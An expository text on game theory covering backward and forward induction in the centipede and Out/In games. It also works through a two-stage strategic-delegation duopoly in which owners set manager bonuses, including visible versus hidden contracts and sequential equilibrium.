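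Halpern gives an example that differs from the Out/In game only in that R gives payoffs of 0, 0. Player 1 would now choose L at the last move, so player 2 would continue, and backward induction leads to 3, 3. But suppose player 1 stays out, fearing that player 2 would stop. At the start, player 2 knows that player 1 would choose L. If player 1 chose In, player 2 would be surprised, would no longer be sure that player 1 would choose L, and could reasonably stop. Each player is rational at every point, given the beliefs they would have if play got there. This is common knowledge, and the game still ends at 2, 2.

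Aumann's definition evaluates player 2's plan using what player 2 knows at the start, which makes stopping irrational. Halpern shows that Aumann's theorem also holds in Stalnaker's kind of model if a surprise never leads a player to consider possible any later play that the player had ruled out before.

The result also changes if players are merely certain of each other's rationality, since people can be certain of something false. Asheim (1999) contrasts Aumann's theorem with one from Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*. Ben-Porath assumes that everyone initially assigns probability 1 to everyone's rationality, to everyone's certainty of it, and so on. Under this assumption, the possible outcomes are those that remain after deleting weakly dominated strategies once and then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones.

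In the Out/In game, this procedure deletes only "In, then L". The game can still end with Out, with In and a stop, or with In, Continue and R, so only 3, 3 is impossible. The ending 4, 0 occurs if player 2 is certain that player 1 will choose Out, sees In, and wrongly concludes that player 1 will choose L, while player 1 has foreseen this mistake.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, avoids part of the controversy by assuming only that players choose rationally at points that play actually reaches, and that this is common knowledge at the start. This assumption is generally too weak to give backward induction, but in the centipede game it is enough to make the first player stop at once. If the last point that play could reach came after the opening move, the player who moves just before it would know that the game was about to end there, and would do better to end it one move earlier.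 So play cannot go past the opening move.

The same argument works in the Out/In game. If play reached the last move, player 1 would choose R, so player 2 would have done better to stop. If player 2 stopped, player 1 would have done better with Out. This yields Out without any assumption about what player 2 would think if surprised by In, so it doesn't support the claim that player 2 would stop after In.

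Binmore's candidate solution keeps the outcome but gives up that claim. In a three-move centipede game, he favours a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 stops at once and player 2 would continue with probability one third, which leaves player 1 indifferent. The Out/In game has an equilibrium with the same numbers, in which entering and then choosing R is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2, the same as Out. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because player 2 should never continue if R is certain to follow. In a later paper, *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), Binmore accepts that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is reinterpreted.

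Neither theorem can establish what a player should believe after an unexpected move, but subgame perfection requires player 2 to respond to In as if player 1 will still follow its strategy for the rest of the game. That assumption is sensible if deviations are mistakes, as in Selten's account, but less convincing if the deviating player had an evident reason to deviate.

### What a choice reveals about intentions

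Ann can take 2 for certain, in which case Bob gets 2 as well, or she can enter a coordination game. In that game Ann and Bob simultaneously choose B or S. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. *Sequential Games* uses this as its opening example of a game with several stages. In reduced strategies it looks like this:

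| | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In, then B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In, then S** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The coordination game has three equilibria: both choose B, both choose S, or both randomise, which gives each player ¾ on average. Subgame perfection allows any of these after In. If the players would coordinate on B, Ann gets 3 by entering, so she enters. If they would coordinate on S or randomise, she would get only 1 or ¾, so she stays out. There is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which Ann takes her 2 because both players expect S after In.

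If Ann enters after all in that equilibrium, she has turned down 2, and choosing S would then give her at most 1. If she knows what she is doing, Bob should conclude that she plans to choose B. His best reply is also B. Ann can work this out too, so she should enter and expect 3. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction because it draws conclusions about later moves from earlier ones.

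Entering is worthwhile for Ann only if she thinks that Bob will choose B with a probability of at least two thirds. Given that belief, her expected payoff is at least 2 from B and at most one third from S, so if she enters, she very probably plans to choose B.

Subgame perfection does not exclude the equilibrium in which Ann stays out, because the coordination game is analyzed as if play had begun there. The 2 that Ann gave up by entering does not appear in the payoffs of that subgame, so both players choosing S is a Nash equilibrium of the subgame whatever happened before. Subgame perfection restricts what players do on off-path branches, but it does not account for what reaching such a branch reveals about the player who caused it.

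When Ann chooses In, Bob can conclude that she does not plan to play S, because "In, then S" is worse for her than Out whatever he does. He does not need to know what anyone expected, only to believe that Ann does not choose a strategy that is certain to leave her worse off than Out. If everyone expected S and Out, Bob might instead conclude that Ann has made a mistake, and it is not clear why her view of the game should prevail over his. This objection has less force here than where the inference depends on a particular equilibrium as its starting point.

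Forward induction does not always conflict with backward induction. In the Out/In game, player 1 can gain by entering only if player 2 continues, and player 1 would then choose R. If player 2 treats In as a deliberate choice, player 2 concludes that player 1 hopes for 4, and stops. In the general version of this principle that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi studied in 2002, players keep believing that the others are rational for as long as the observed moves allow it, and this is common belief among them. In games with perfect information and no ties, the principle leads to the backward-induction outcome. In Ann's game, it leads Ann to enter and get 3.

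The inference becomes harder to accept when it takes more steps. *Sequential Games* also describes a coordination game in which Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 1 in one equilibrium, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 4 in the other, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. Before they play, Bob can burn 2 units of his money in front of Ann.

If Bob burned the money and then aimed at Ann's favourite equilibrium, he would get at most −1, while without burning he cannot get less than 0. Ann should therefore take burning as a sign that Bob aims at his own favourite and go along with it, which would give Bob 4 − 2 = 2. Since Bob can secure 2 by burning, it also makes no sense for him to keep the money and aim at Ann's favourite, which pays him at most 1. So if Bob does not burn the money, Ann should again conclude that he aims at his own favourite, and he gets 4.

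Bob gets his preferred equilibrium because he could have burned money and did not. Subgame perfection alone also allows the equilibrium in which he burns nothing and gets 1. Forward induction rules that equilibrium out by reasoning about the off-path branch where he burns money, but only if Ann follows the whole chain of reasoning and draws a conclusion from Bob's choice not to burn any.

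## A worked two-stage game with parameter choice

In the entry game, the incumbent's threat to fight is not credible because the incumbent would rather accommodate once the entrant is in. The incumbent's owner could make the threat credible by leaving the decision to a manager who cares more about market share than about profit. If the entrant knows that such a manager would fight, it stays out, and the owner keeps the monopoly payoff of 4 without a price war.

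Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, uses an entry example to argue that firms that try to maximize profit do not always earn the most. He quotes Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that hiring thugs or sadists to guard prisoners makes a threat believable. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, study managers' pay in markets with few sellers. Owners first choose their managers' incentives, and the managers then compete, so the incentive scheme is the parameter of a two-stage game.

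### The delegation game

Two firms make the same good at a cost of 5 per unit. The price is 20 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. Each firm has an owner and a manager.

1. The owners simultaneously choose bonuses θ₁ and θ₂, each between 0 and 7 per unit sold.
2. Everyone learns both bonuses.
3. The managers simultaneously choose outputs. Manager i wants to maximise profit plus bonus, (15 − q₁ − q₂)qᵢ + θᵢqᵢ.
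4. Owner i receives the profit before the bonus, (15 − q₁ − q₂)qᵢ.

The 15 is the highest possible price minus the unit cost. Capping the bonuses at 7 keeps the price above cost and both outputs positive in every second-stage equilibrium, so the same formula applies in each.

Fershtman and Judd explain that the owner can ignore the bonus because the owner also sets a fixed salary and has to offer only as much in total as the manager could earn elsewhere. An owner who raises the bonus can lower the salary to match, so the manager's total pay stays the same. The bonus can also be small. A manager who gets a salary plus 1% of "profit plus 3 per unit" makes the same choices as one who gets all of it.

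Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that firms rarely change these contracts, so rival managers would learn each other's incentives over time. They also argue that each owner wants the rival manager to know the incentives that owner has set.

### The procedure

The method is backward induction, one subgame at a time, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium*. For a two-stage game with parameter choice, this comes to three steps, followed by a check and a full statement of the answer:

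1. Solve the second stage for every pair of parameters.
2. Substitute the solution into the payoffs, so that they depend only on the parameters.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium in the parameters.
4. Check that no deviation pays.
5. State the parameters together with the complete response functions.

**Step 1.** Take any pair of bonuses as given. If manager 1 produces slightly more, profit plus bonus changes at the rate 15 + θ₁ − 2q₁ − q₂. At the best output this rate is zero, so

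q₁ = (15 + θ₁ − q₂)/2.

This is manager 1's reaction function, which gives the best output for each output of the rival. Manager 2 has the same function with the labels swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

qᵢ = (15 + 2θᵢ − θⱼ)/3.

An extra unit of bonus raises the output of the manager who receives it by 2/3 and lowers the rival's output by 1/3.

**Step 2.** Total output is (30 + θ₁ + θ₂)/3, so each unit sells for (15 − θ₁ − θ₂)/3 more than it costs. Owner i's profit is therefore

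Vᵢ(θ₁, θ₂) = (15 − θᵢ − θⱼ)(15 + 2θᵢ − θⱼ)/9.

The outputs have disappeared, and what remains is a one-shot game between the owners.

**Step 3.** Owner i's profit is highest where 15 − 4θᵢ − θⱼ = 0, so the best reply to a rival's bonus of θⱼ is

θᵢ = (15 − θⱼ)/4.

Each bonus is a best reply to the other only when both are 3. Each manager then produces 6, the price is 8, and each owner earns 3 × 6 = 18. Without bonuses, each manager would produce 5, the price would be 10, and each owner would earn 25.

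**Step 4.** The one-shot deviation principle reduces the number of deviations to check. A one-shot deviation changes what one player does at one point in the game and holds everything else fixed, including that player's own later actions. If no such change benefits the player who makes it at any point, reached or not, the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The test also rules out gains from changing the parameter and the later action together, which a player who moves in both stages could do. Whatever parameter the player switches to, the response function already gives the best action in the subgame that follows. Changing both therefore gives a payoff no higher than changing the parameter alone, and the test has already established that this does not raise the player's payoff.

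The one-shot deviation principle can fail in games that never end. Suppose a player earns 1 for continuing forever and 0 for stopping at any point, and plans to stop at every turn. Continuing once and then stopping gains nothing, but continuing forever gains 1. MIT OpenCourseWare therefore states the principle for games in which differences in the very distant future hardly affect payoffs. Every two-stage game meets this condition.

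In the delegation game, owners and managers are different people, and each of them moves once. After any pair of bonuses, a manager who departs from the formula by d units loses d², so neither manager gains by departing. If owner 2 sets a bonus of 3 and both managers follow the formula, owner 1's profit is 18 − 2(θ₁ − 3)²/9. This is 16 with no bonus, 18 with a bonus of 3 and about 14.4 with a bonus of 7. Owner 2's profits are the same when owner 1 sets a bonus of 3.

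**Step 5.** Each owner's equilibrium strategy is to set a bonus of 3, and manager i's is to produce (15 + 2θᵢ − θⱼ)/3 after every pair of bonuses. "θ = 3, q = 6" describes only the equilibrium path.

The short version, "θ = 3, q = 6", doesn't specify how manager 2 would respond if owner 1 dropped the bonus. If both managers follow the formula, manager 2 raises output from 6 to 7, manager 1 produces 4, and owner 1 earns 16. If manager 2 instead stays at 6, as a manager who could not see the change would, manager 1 produces 4.5 and owner 1 earns 20.25. A bonus of 3 is therefore owner 1's best choice in the first case but not in the second.

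The three papers of 1985 to 1987 do not all use the same contract. According to *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011), managers maximise a combination of profit and quantity in Vickers, and a combination of profit and revenue in Fershtman and Judd and in Sklivas. The difference does not matter in this example, because a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on revenue has the same effect as a bonus of 3 per unit. With these weights, the manager counts only 40% of the unit cost, or 2 instead of 5. Fershtman and Judd's general formula gives the weight of 0.4 on profit for these costs and this demand. If the unit cost is low enough, the formula makes the weight on profit negative, because the equilibrium bonus is then larger than the unit cost.

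### The owners' dilemma

If the owners could choose only between no bonus and a bonus of 3, their profits would be:

| | Owner 2: no bonus | Owner 2: bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1: no bonus** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Owner 1: bonus of 3** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

When only owner 1 pays the bonus, manager 1 produces 7, manager 2 produces 4, and the price is 9. Paying the bonus raises owner 1's profit from 25 to 28 if owner 2 doesn't pay it, and from 16 to 18 if owner 2 does. Both owners therefore pay it and earn 18 each, although each would earn 25 if neither paid it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit because the price falls from 10 to 8.

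With the full range of bonuses, 3 is no longer the best reply to every bonus the rival could choose. The best reply to no bonus is 3.75, and the best reply to a bonus of 7 is 2. The best reply always lies between these two values, so a bonus of 2 is better than no bonus whatever the rival does. An owner who expects the rival to stay between 2 and 3.75 will choose a bonus between about 2.81 and 3.25. Each further round of this reasoning narrows the range, which converges to 3.

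An agreement to pay no bonuses would not last unless it could be enforced. If owner 2 kept to it, owner 1 could earn 28.125 by secretly planning a bonus of 3.75 and then setting it openly.

Fershtman and Judd show that when firms' costs are unequal, bonuses make production more efficient. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 4 and firm 2's is 6. Without bonuses, the firms produce 6 and 4. In equilibrium, owner 1 sets a bonus of 4 and owner 2 a bonus of 2, and the firms produce 8 and 4, which raises the low-cost firm's market share from 60% to two thirds. Both owners still earn less than without bonuses, with firm 1's profit falling from 36 to 32 and firm 2's from 16 to 8.

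### Where the gain from a bonus comes from

A bonus makes a manager produce more than the amount that maximises profit, so it is not obvious why an owner who cares only about profit would pay one. We start with no bonuses, so both managers produce 5, and then owner 1 introduces a small one.

A small bonus makes manager 1 produce more, but this has almost no direct effect on owner 1's profit. Manager 1 was already producing the profit-maximising amount against a rival output of 5, and near a maximum a small change in output barely changes profit. Owner 1 gains because manager 2 responds by producing less, by 1/3 of a unit for each unit of bonus. This cut by itself raises the price by 1/3 per unit of bonus. Since firm 1 sells 5 units, owner 1's entire gain is 5/3 per unit of bonus.

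Princeton University's *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games* separates these effects for any game in which a player invests and then competes. The direct effect is the change in the player's payoff from the investment when both players' later actions stay the same. The strategic effect is what the player gains or loses because the investment changes the rival's action. If the player chose the investment and the later action at the same time as the rival acted, only the direct effect would count. In the delegation game, the direct effect is zero because the bonus does not appear in the owner's profit.

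As the bonus grows, the extra output starts to hurt. With a bonus of θ₁, manager 1 produces up to the point where one more unit would reduce profit by θ₁. A further unit of bonus adds 2/3 to manager 1's output, which costs 2θ₁/3, and takes 1/3 off manager 2's, which is worth q₁/3. The net gain is

(q₁ − 2θ₁)/3.

Owner 1 should therefore raise the bonus until it is half of manager 1's output. The equilibrium bonus of 3 is half of 6.

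Now suppose only owner 1 can set a bonus, so owner 2's bonus is zero. Owner 1's best bonus is 15/4 = 3.75. Manager 1 then produces 7.5, manager 2 produces 3.75, and the price is 8.75. Owner 1 earns 28.125 and owner 2 earns about 14.06.

This is what firm 1 would earn as a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to its output before the other firm chooses, like firm 1 in the Ohio State notes. Owner 1 cannot commit to an output directly, but the bonus leads manager 1 to produce the leader's best output, 7.5, and manager 2 expects this and responds to it. Fershtman and Judd describe each owner as a Stackelberg leader towards the other firm's manager. When both owners try to lead, each pushes its own manager to produce more, and total output rises from 10 to 12.

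The order of moves in the second stage also matters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the managers choose their outputs in sequence, each seeing the earlier choices. With two firms, only the second mover's owner then pays a bonus. Owner 1 has nothing to gain by distorting manager 1's incentives, because manager 1 already takes the rival's reply into account. Owner 2 benefits from paying a bonus because manager 1 knows owner 2's bonus and produces less, expecting an aggressive reply.

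With the numbers used here, owner 2 sets a bonus of 5, manager 1 produces 5, and manager 2 produces 7.5. Owner 2 earns 18.75 and owner 1 earns 12.5. Without bonuses, the first mover would have earned 28.125 and the second mover about 14.06, so delegation reverses the first-mover advantage.

### Price competition

The same reasoning gives the opposite result if the managers set prices instead of outputs. Suppose the firms sell similar but not identical goods, and firm i sells 20 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units when it charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ. The unit cost is still 5. Without bonuses both managers charge 10, each firm sells 10 units, and each owner earns 50.

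If owner 1 introduces a bonus per unit sold, manager 1 cuts firm 1's price to sell more, by 8/15 for each unit of bonus. Manager 2 responds by cutting firm 2's price by 2/15, which reduces firm 1's sales by 2/15 of a unit. Firm 1 earns 5 on each unit, so the response lowers owner 1's profit by 2/3 per unit of bonus. The strategic effect is now negative, so owner 1 would prefer to deduct money from the manager's pay for each unit sold.

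If the owners can set negative bonuses, each deducts 15/22, or about 0.68, per unit in equilibrium. Both managers charge about 10.45, and each owner earns about 52.07. The weight on profit is about 1.14, which agrees with Fershtman and Judd's general result that the weight is above 1 under price competition with linear demand. Both owners gain from delegation, and customers pay more. Sklivas also found that delegation moves quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

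The sign depends on how the rival responds to aggressive play (a higher output or a lower price). The standard terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. Firms' choices are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers the other's marginal profit from being aggressive, and strategic complements if it raises that marginal profit. In the output game, each extra unit from firm 1 lowers the price manager 2 can get for another unit, so manager 2 produces less. In the price game, a price cut by firm 1 takes customers from firm 2 and makes a price cut more attractive to manager 2.

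Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole combined this distinction with a second one in 1984, namely whether the first-stage choice makes a player more or less aggressive later. They gave the four cases names that economists still use:

| | The parameter makes its owner more aggressive | The parameter makes its owner less aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic substitutes: the rival backs off** | "Top dog": choose more of it | "Lean and hungry": choose less of it |
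| **Strategic complements: the rival responds in kind** | "Puppy dog": choose less of it | "Fat cat": choose more of it |

"More" and "less" are relative to what the player would choose if the rival did not react. A sales bonus makes a manager more aggressive, so the delegation game is a top-dog case when firms compete in outputs and a puppy-dog case when they compete in prices.

Outputs are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements only for some kinds of demand, including the linear demand in both examples. Bulow and colleagues point out that prices and outputs can each be either substitutes or complements in this sense. In their example of outputs as strategic complements, demand has constant elasticity, which means that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage.

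The classification also assumes that the first-stage choice affects the rival only through the player's own later action. *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1999) shows that the clear division into four cases breaks down without this assumption. The bonus satisfies the assumption, since manager 2's reaction function, (15 + θ₂ − q₁)/2, does not contain θ₁. Advertising that draws customers away from a rival might not, because it could change the rival's best price even if the advertiser's own price stayed the same.

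*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* uses a distorted belief as the parameter instead of a payment. Players treat each other more gently than they would if they played a best reply when their choices are strategic complements, and more harshly when they are strategic substitutes. Its examples are again price competition and output competition.

### Contracts that fix the output

The result also depends on which contracts the owners can write. Fershtman and Judd ask what happens if an owner can order a manager to produce a certain amount. Suppose owner 2 orders an output of 5. Manager 2 will then produce 5 whatever bonus manager 1 has, so owner 1 does best by having manager 1 produce 5 as well. It is therefore an equilibrium for both owners to order an output of 5, and each earns 25.

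Two bonuses of 3 are still an equilibrium in the enlarged game. Against a rival manager with a bonus of 3, firm 1's best output is 6, and owner 1 earns 18 whether an order or a bonus brings it about. The enlarged game also has the equilibrium with orders, which both owners prefer. Fershtman and Judd expect the owners to see this and settle on the equilibrium with orders, so they do not find the bonus equilibrium convincing if the owners know everything about the market in advance.

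Their answer is that owners have incomplete information. Suppose demand turns out weaker than expected and the price is 20 − 2(q₁ + q₂). Managers ordered to produce 5 each would drive the price to zero, while managers with bonuses of 3 would adjust, producing 3 each and selling at 8. When the owners are uncertain only about this slope, the equilibrium bonuses stay the same, because the slope changes the scale of the market but not the owners' best replies.

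Owners who want this flexibility could also tell their managers to maximise profit, which would again give each owner 25 when the price is 20 − q₁ − q₂. But a manager who can adjust to demand will also adjust to the rival's bonus, so each owner again has a reason to offer a bonus.

Uncertainty about costs weakens the incentive to distort. If each firm's unit cost averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two costs are independent, the equilibrium weight on profit rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 under Fershtman and Judd's formula. Owners must choose one weight for all possible costs, and a weight that suits the average cost will be wrong in most cases.

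The equilibrium bonus also depends on the number of firms. With n firms that each have a unit cost of 5, and a price of 20 minus total output, it is 15(n − 1)/(n² + 1). A monopolist pays no bonus because there is no rival to influence. The bonus is 3 with either two or three firms, then falls to about 1.34 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred, because each rival has less to gain or lose from what any single manager does. Fershtman and Judd conclude that owners distort incentives only in markets between monopoly and perfect competition.

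### Evidence from firms and laboratories

Field evidence is scarce but points in the predicted direction. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) describes two studies of executive pay. Kedia (2006) found that pay depended more on sales and less on profits in industries where firms' choices were strategic substitutes than in those where they were complements. Bloomfield (2018) found that, among industries with output competition, revenue-based incentives were more common in the more concentrated ones. Neither finding establishes that owners chose the contracts to influence their rivals, since sales targets have other uses.

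Laboratory experiments test the second-stage responses more directly. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had owners in a duopoly with output competition choose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. Owners rarely chose the bonus, although the theory predicts that they would. Huck and colleagues argue that the owners were right to avoid it, because the managers did not play the predicted equilibrium when only one of them had a bonus.

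In the delegation game, if owner 2 offers no bonus, a bonus of 3 raises owner 1's profit from 25 to 28 only because manager 2 cuts output from 5 to 4. If manager 2 stays at 5, manager 1's best output is 6.5 and owner 1 earns 3.5 × 6.5 = 22.75, so an owner who expects this should not pay the bonus.

A later experiment, *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts*, let owners choose both the type of contract and its terms, and found that managers' outputs did not respond to either in the way the theory predicts. If managers do not react to a rival's contract, the strategic effect disappears, and the owner no longer has a reason to pay for anything other than profit.

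## Fixed second-stage actions and hidden parameters

The managers in the delegation experiments removed the strategic effect of a bonus by not reacting to it. The Nash condition holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player deviates, but an analyst can easily misread this as holding their actions fixed, and so remove the effect by mistake. Manager 2's strategy is a response function to both observed bonuses, so manager 2's output can change while the strategy stays fixed.

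The table tests two proposed equilibria of the delegation game both ways. In each row, owner 1 deviates, and manager 1 produces the best output for the new bonus.

| Proposed equilibrium | Owner 1 switches to | Profit before | Profit if manager 2's output stays fixed | Profit if manager 2 responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses of 3, outputs of 6 | no bonus | 18 | 20.25 | 16 |
| No bonuses, outputs of 5 | a bonus of 3 | 25 | 22.75 | 28 |

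With the rival's output fixed, the test gives the wrong answer in both rows. It rejects the equilibrium bonuses of 3 and accepts a pair of zero bonuses, although either owner could gain by introducing a bonus.

These errors do not depend on the particular numbers. If manager 2 produces q whatever happens, manager 1 responds to a bonus of θ₁ by producing (15 + θ₁ − q)/2, and owner 1 earns

((15 − q)² − θ₁²)/4.

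When the rival's output is fixed, the bonus has no strategic effect and only causes a loss, because it leads the manager to produce too much. The test therefore favours a bonus of zero for every q.

Suppose each manager ignores the rival's bonus and produces (10 + θᵢ)/2, which is 5 without a bonus. If neither owner pays a bonus, neither can gain by offering one, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game with observed bonuses. It is not subgame perfect. If owner 1 set a bonus of 3, manager 1 would produce 6.5, and manager 2 would do better with 4.25 than with 5. Manager 2's plan to produce 5 anyway is therefore not credible, like the incumbent's plan to fight in the entry game, although both owners would be better off if everyone believed it.

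### When the rival cannot see the bonus

Suppose the delegation game is the same except that each manager learns only the bonus in their own contract, and everyone knows this. Owner 1 can still pick any bonus, but manager 2 doesn't see the choice and so cannot vary output in response to it. It is now correct to hold manager 2's output fixed when owner 1 deviates.

Let q₂ be the output that everyone expects from manager 2. By the formula above, owner 1's best bonus is zero whatever q₂ is, and the same goes for owner 2. The outcome is the same as without delegation, with outputs of 5 and profits of 25 each. Manager i's full strategy is to produce (10 + θᵢ)/2 after a bonus of θᵢ. A unit of bonus therefore adds half a unit to the manager's own output, compared with two thirds when the rival can see the bonus and cut output in response.

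Bonuses of 3 are not an equilibrium when bonuses are secret. If each manager were producing 6, owner 1 could drop the bonus and earn 20.25. This figure assumes that manager 2 keeps producing 6, which is correct only when manager 2 cannot see the change.

Hiding both bonuses is better for the owners and worse for customers, yet each owner would like the rival manager to see the bonus. Suppose owner 1's bonus is visible and owner 2's is hidden, and everyone knows this. Owner 2 cannot influence manager 1 and pays no bonus. Owner 1 then sets 3.75 and earns 28.125, as in the case where only owner 1 could pay a bonus at all. If the owners could decide beforehand whether to publish their contracts, their profits would be:

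| | Owner 2 publishes | Owner 2 keeps the bonus secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 publishes** | 18, 18 | 28.1, 14.1 |
| **Owner 1 keeps the bonus secret** | 14.1, 28.1 | 25, 25 |

Publishing is better whatever the other owner does, and both end up with 18. This is the owners' dilemma again, one step earlier.

There is disagreement about how visible managers' contracts are in practice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos quote an argument that many countries require listed companies to disclose what they pay their managers. They also report the economist Michael Katz's objection that these disclosures give the sums paid but not the rule that produced them, which is what a rival manager needs to know.

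A second-stage strategy is a function of what the player knows when choosing the action. That is the whole pair (p₁, p₂) when parameters are observed, and only the player's own parameter when they are hidden. Even with hidden parameters, the strategy should not be reduced to a single number. When owner 1 secretly changes the bonus, the rival's output stays fixed, but manager 1 has read the new contract and adjusts output. If we fixed both outputs at 6, owner 1 would earn 18 after every bonus, so a bonus of 3 would pass the test in the hidden game, where it should fail.

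*Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, in which the first-stage parameter is a distorted belief, includes the same principle in its definition of equilibrium. After one player deviates, the game between the two biased players may have several equilibria. The definition excludes those in which the other player changes behaviour without perceiving any change in the deviator's strategy. If the definition dropped either this condition or its separate condition on the shape of the beliefs, it would allow a very large set of outcomes in various classes of games.

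### Why subgame perfection loses its force

Every pair (θ₁, θ₂) starts a subgame when bonuses are observed, but no pair does when they are hidden. Manager 2 cannot tell the point after (3, 0) from the point after (0, 0), so both lie in one information set, and the only subgame is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium is then subgame perfect, so the requirement that ruled out empty threats when bonuses were observed has no effect here.

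In one example, both owners set a bonus of 3 and both managers produce 6. Each manager's strategy is to produce 6 after a bonus of 3 and 9 after any other bonus. If owner 1 drops the bonus, manager 1 produces 9, total output is 15, the price falls to the unit cost, and owner 1 earns nothing. So owner 1 keeps paying the bonus and earns 18. Each manager's output of 6 is the best choice given a bonus of 3 and a rival output of 6. Nobody gains by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the hidden game.

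The equilibrium depends on a threat by owner 1's own manager to produce 9 after a bonus of zero, even though manager 1 would then want to produce 4.5. Subgame perfection does not rule out this threat, because manager 1's decision after a bonus of zero does not start a subgame.

Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, does exclude the threat. It consists of strategies and of beliefs that assign probabilities to the points in each information set. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, state its two conditions. The first is that every player's strategy is optimal at every information set, given the player's beliefs there and the other players' strategies. The second, consistency, limits which beliefs are allowed at information sets that the equilibrium strategies never reach. It requires the strategies and beliefs to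 be the limit of a sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability, paired with the beliefs those strategies imply. Because play can reach every information set under such strategies, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a belief at each one.

In the hidden delegation game, consistency determines what manager 1 believes after an unexpected contract. The owners choose their bonuses independently, so an unexpected bonus from owner 1 is no evidence about owner 2's choice. Manager 1 therefore still expects the same output from manager 2 and chooses the best reply to it, given the new bonus. This reply is again (15 + θ₁ − q₂)/2 for every θ₁, so owner 1 should again pay no bonus.

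The extra requirement affects the outcome here because the owner and the manager are different people. If one player secretly chose a capacity and then a price, a Nash equilibrium would already rule out any gain from changing both together. That player's plan after its own secret deviation could still be suboptimal, and sequential equilibrium would correct this without changing on-path play.

### What hidden contracts can still do

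The result for the delegation game is an instance of a more general one. In economics, a principal is someone who hires another person, the agent, to act on their behalf. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concluded that a contract between the two cannot commit the principal to anything if outsiders cannot see it, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes are concerned. This holds when everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting an agent to do the job, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

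Koçkesen and Ok prove a version for sequential equilibrium, for games in which one of two players, the principal, may hire an agent. Every equilibrium outcome with hidden contracts is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the game the two players would play without an agent. The other player cannot react to the contract's terms, so the principal gains nothing by distorting the agent's choices along the equilibrium path and would secretly change any contract that did so. The agent therefore plays a best reply under the principal's own preferences, and the other player plays a best reply to that, which satisfies the conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the game without an agent.

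So if the principals' game has simultaneous moves and only one Nash equilibrium, hidden contracts don't change its outcome. The output game without managers is one such game, with equilibrium outputs of 5. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that this creates severe difficulties for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, which all assume that contracts are visible.

Katz also shows that the result has a limit, because contract terms that exist only to motivate the agent or to share risk can commit the agent as a side effect. Suppose everyone knows that manager 1 will not put in the necessary work without a bonus of 3 per unit. Manager 2 can then infer the bonus without seeing the contract, and so produces 4. If the bonus costs owner 1 nothing else, the profit is 28, as it would be with a visible bonus. The commitment is credible because owner 1 has a reason to pay the bonus that is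 unrelated to the rival.

Hidden contracts can matter without any such side effect when the principals' game has sequential moves. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) describe situations in which a player benefits from hiring a delegate under an unseen contract instead of acting in person. Whether the player benefits depends on whether the situation repeats, how likely outsiders are to see the contract, and the kind of delegation. A principal can pay the delegate for certain results or give the delegate a strategy to follow.

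Koçkesen and Ok explain the mechanism with a small ultimatum game. Player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which gives player 1 $1 and player 2 $5. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 makes the low offer and player 2 accepts. In another Nash equilibrium, player 2 threatens to refuse the low offer and so gets the high one, but the threat is not credible because player 2 would rather accept $1 than get nothing.

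Now suppose player 2 can hire a delegate to respond instead, at a total cost of less than $4. A tough contract pays the delegate for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. A weak contract pays for accepting either. If player 1 could see the contract, player 2 would choose the tough one and get the high offer. Even if player 1 sees only that there is a delegate, there are sequential equilibria in which player 2 hires one, chooses the tough contract with a probability of at least 4/5, and receives the high offer. If the contract is tough with probability p, player 1 earns 5(1 − p) on average from a low offer and 1 for certain from a high offer, so the high offer is at least as good when p is at least 4/5.

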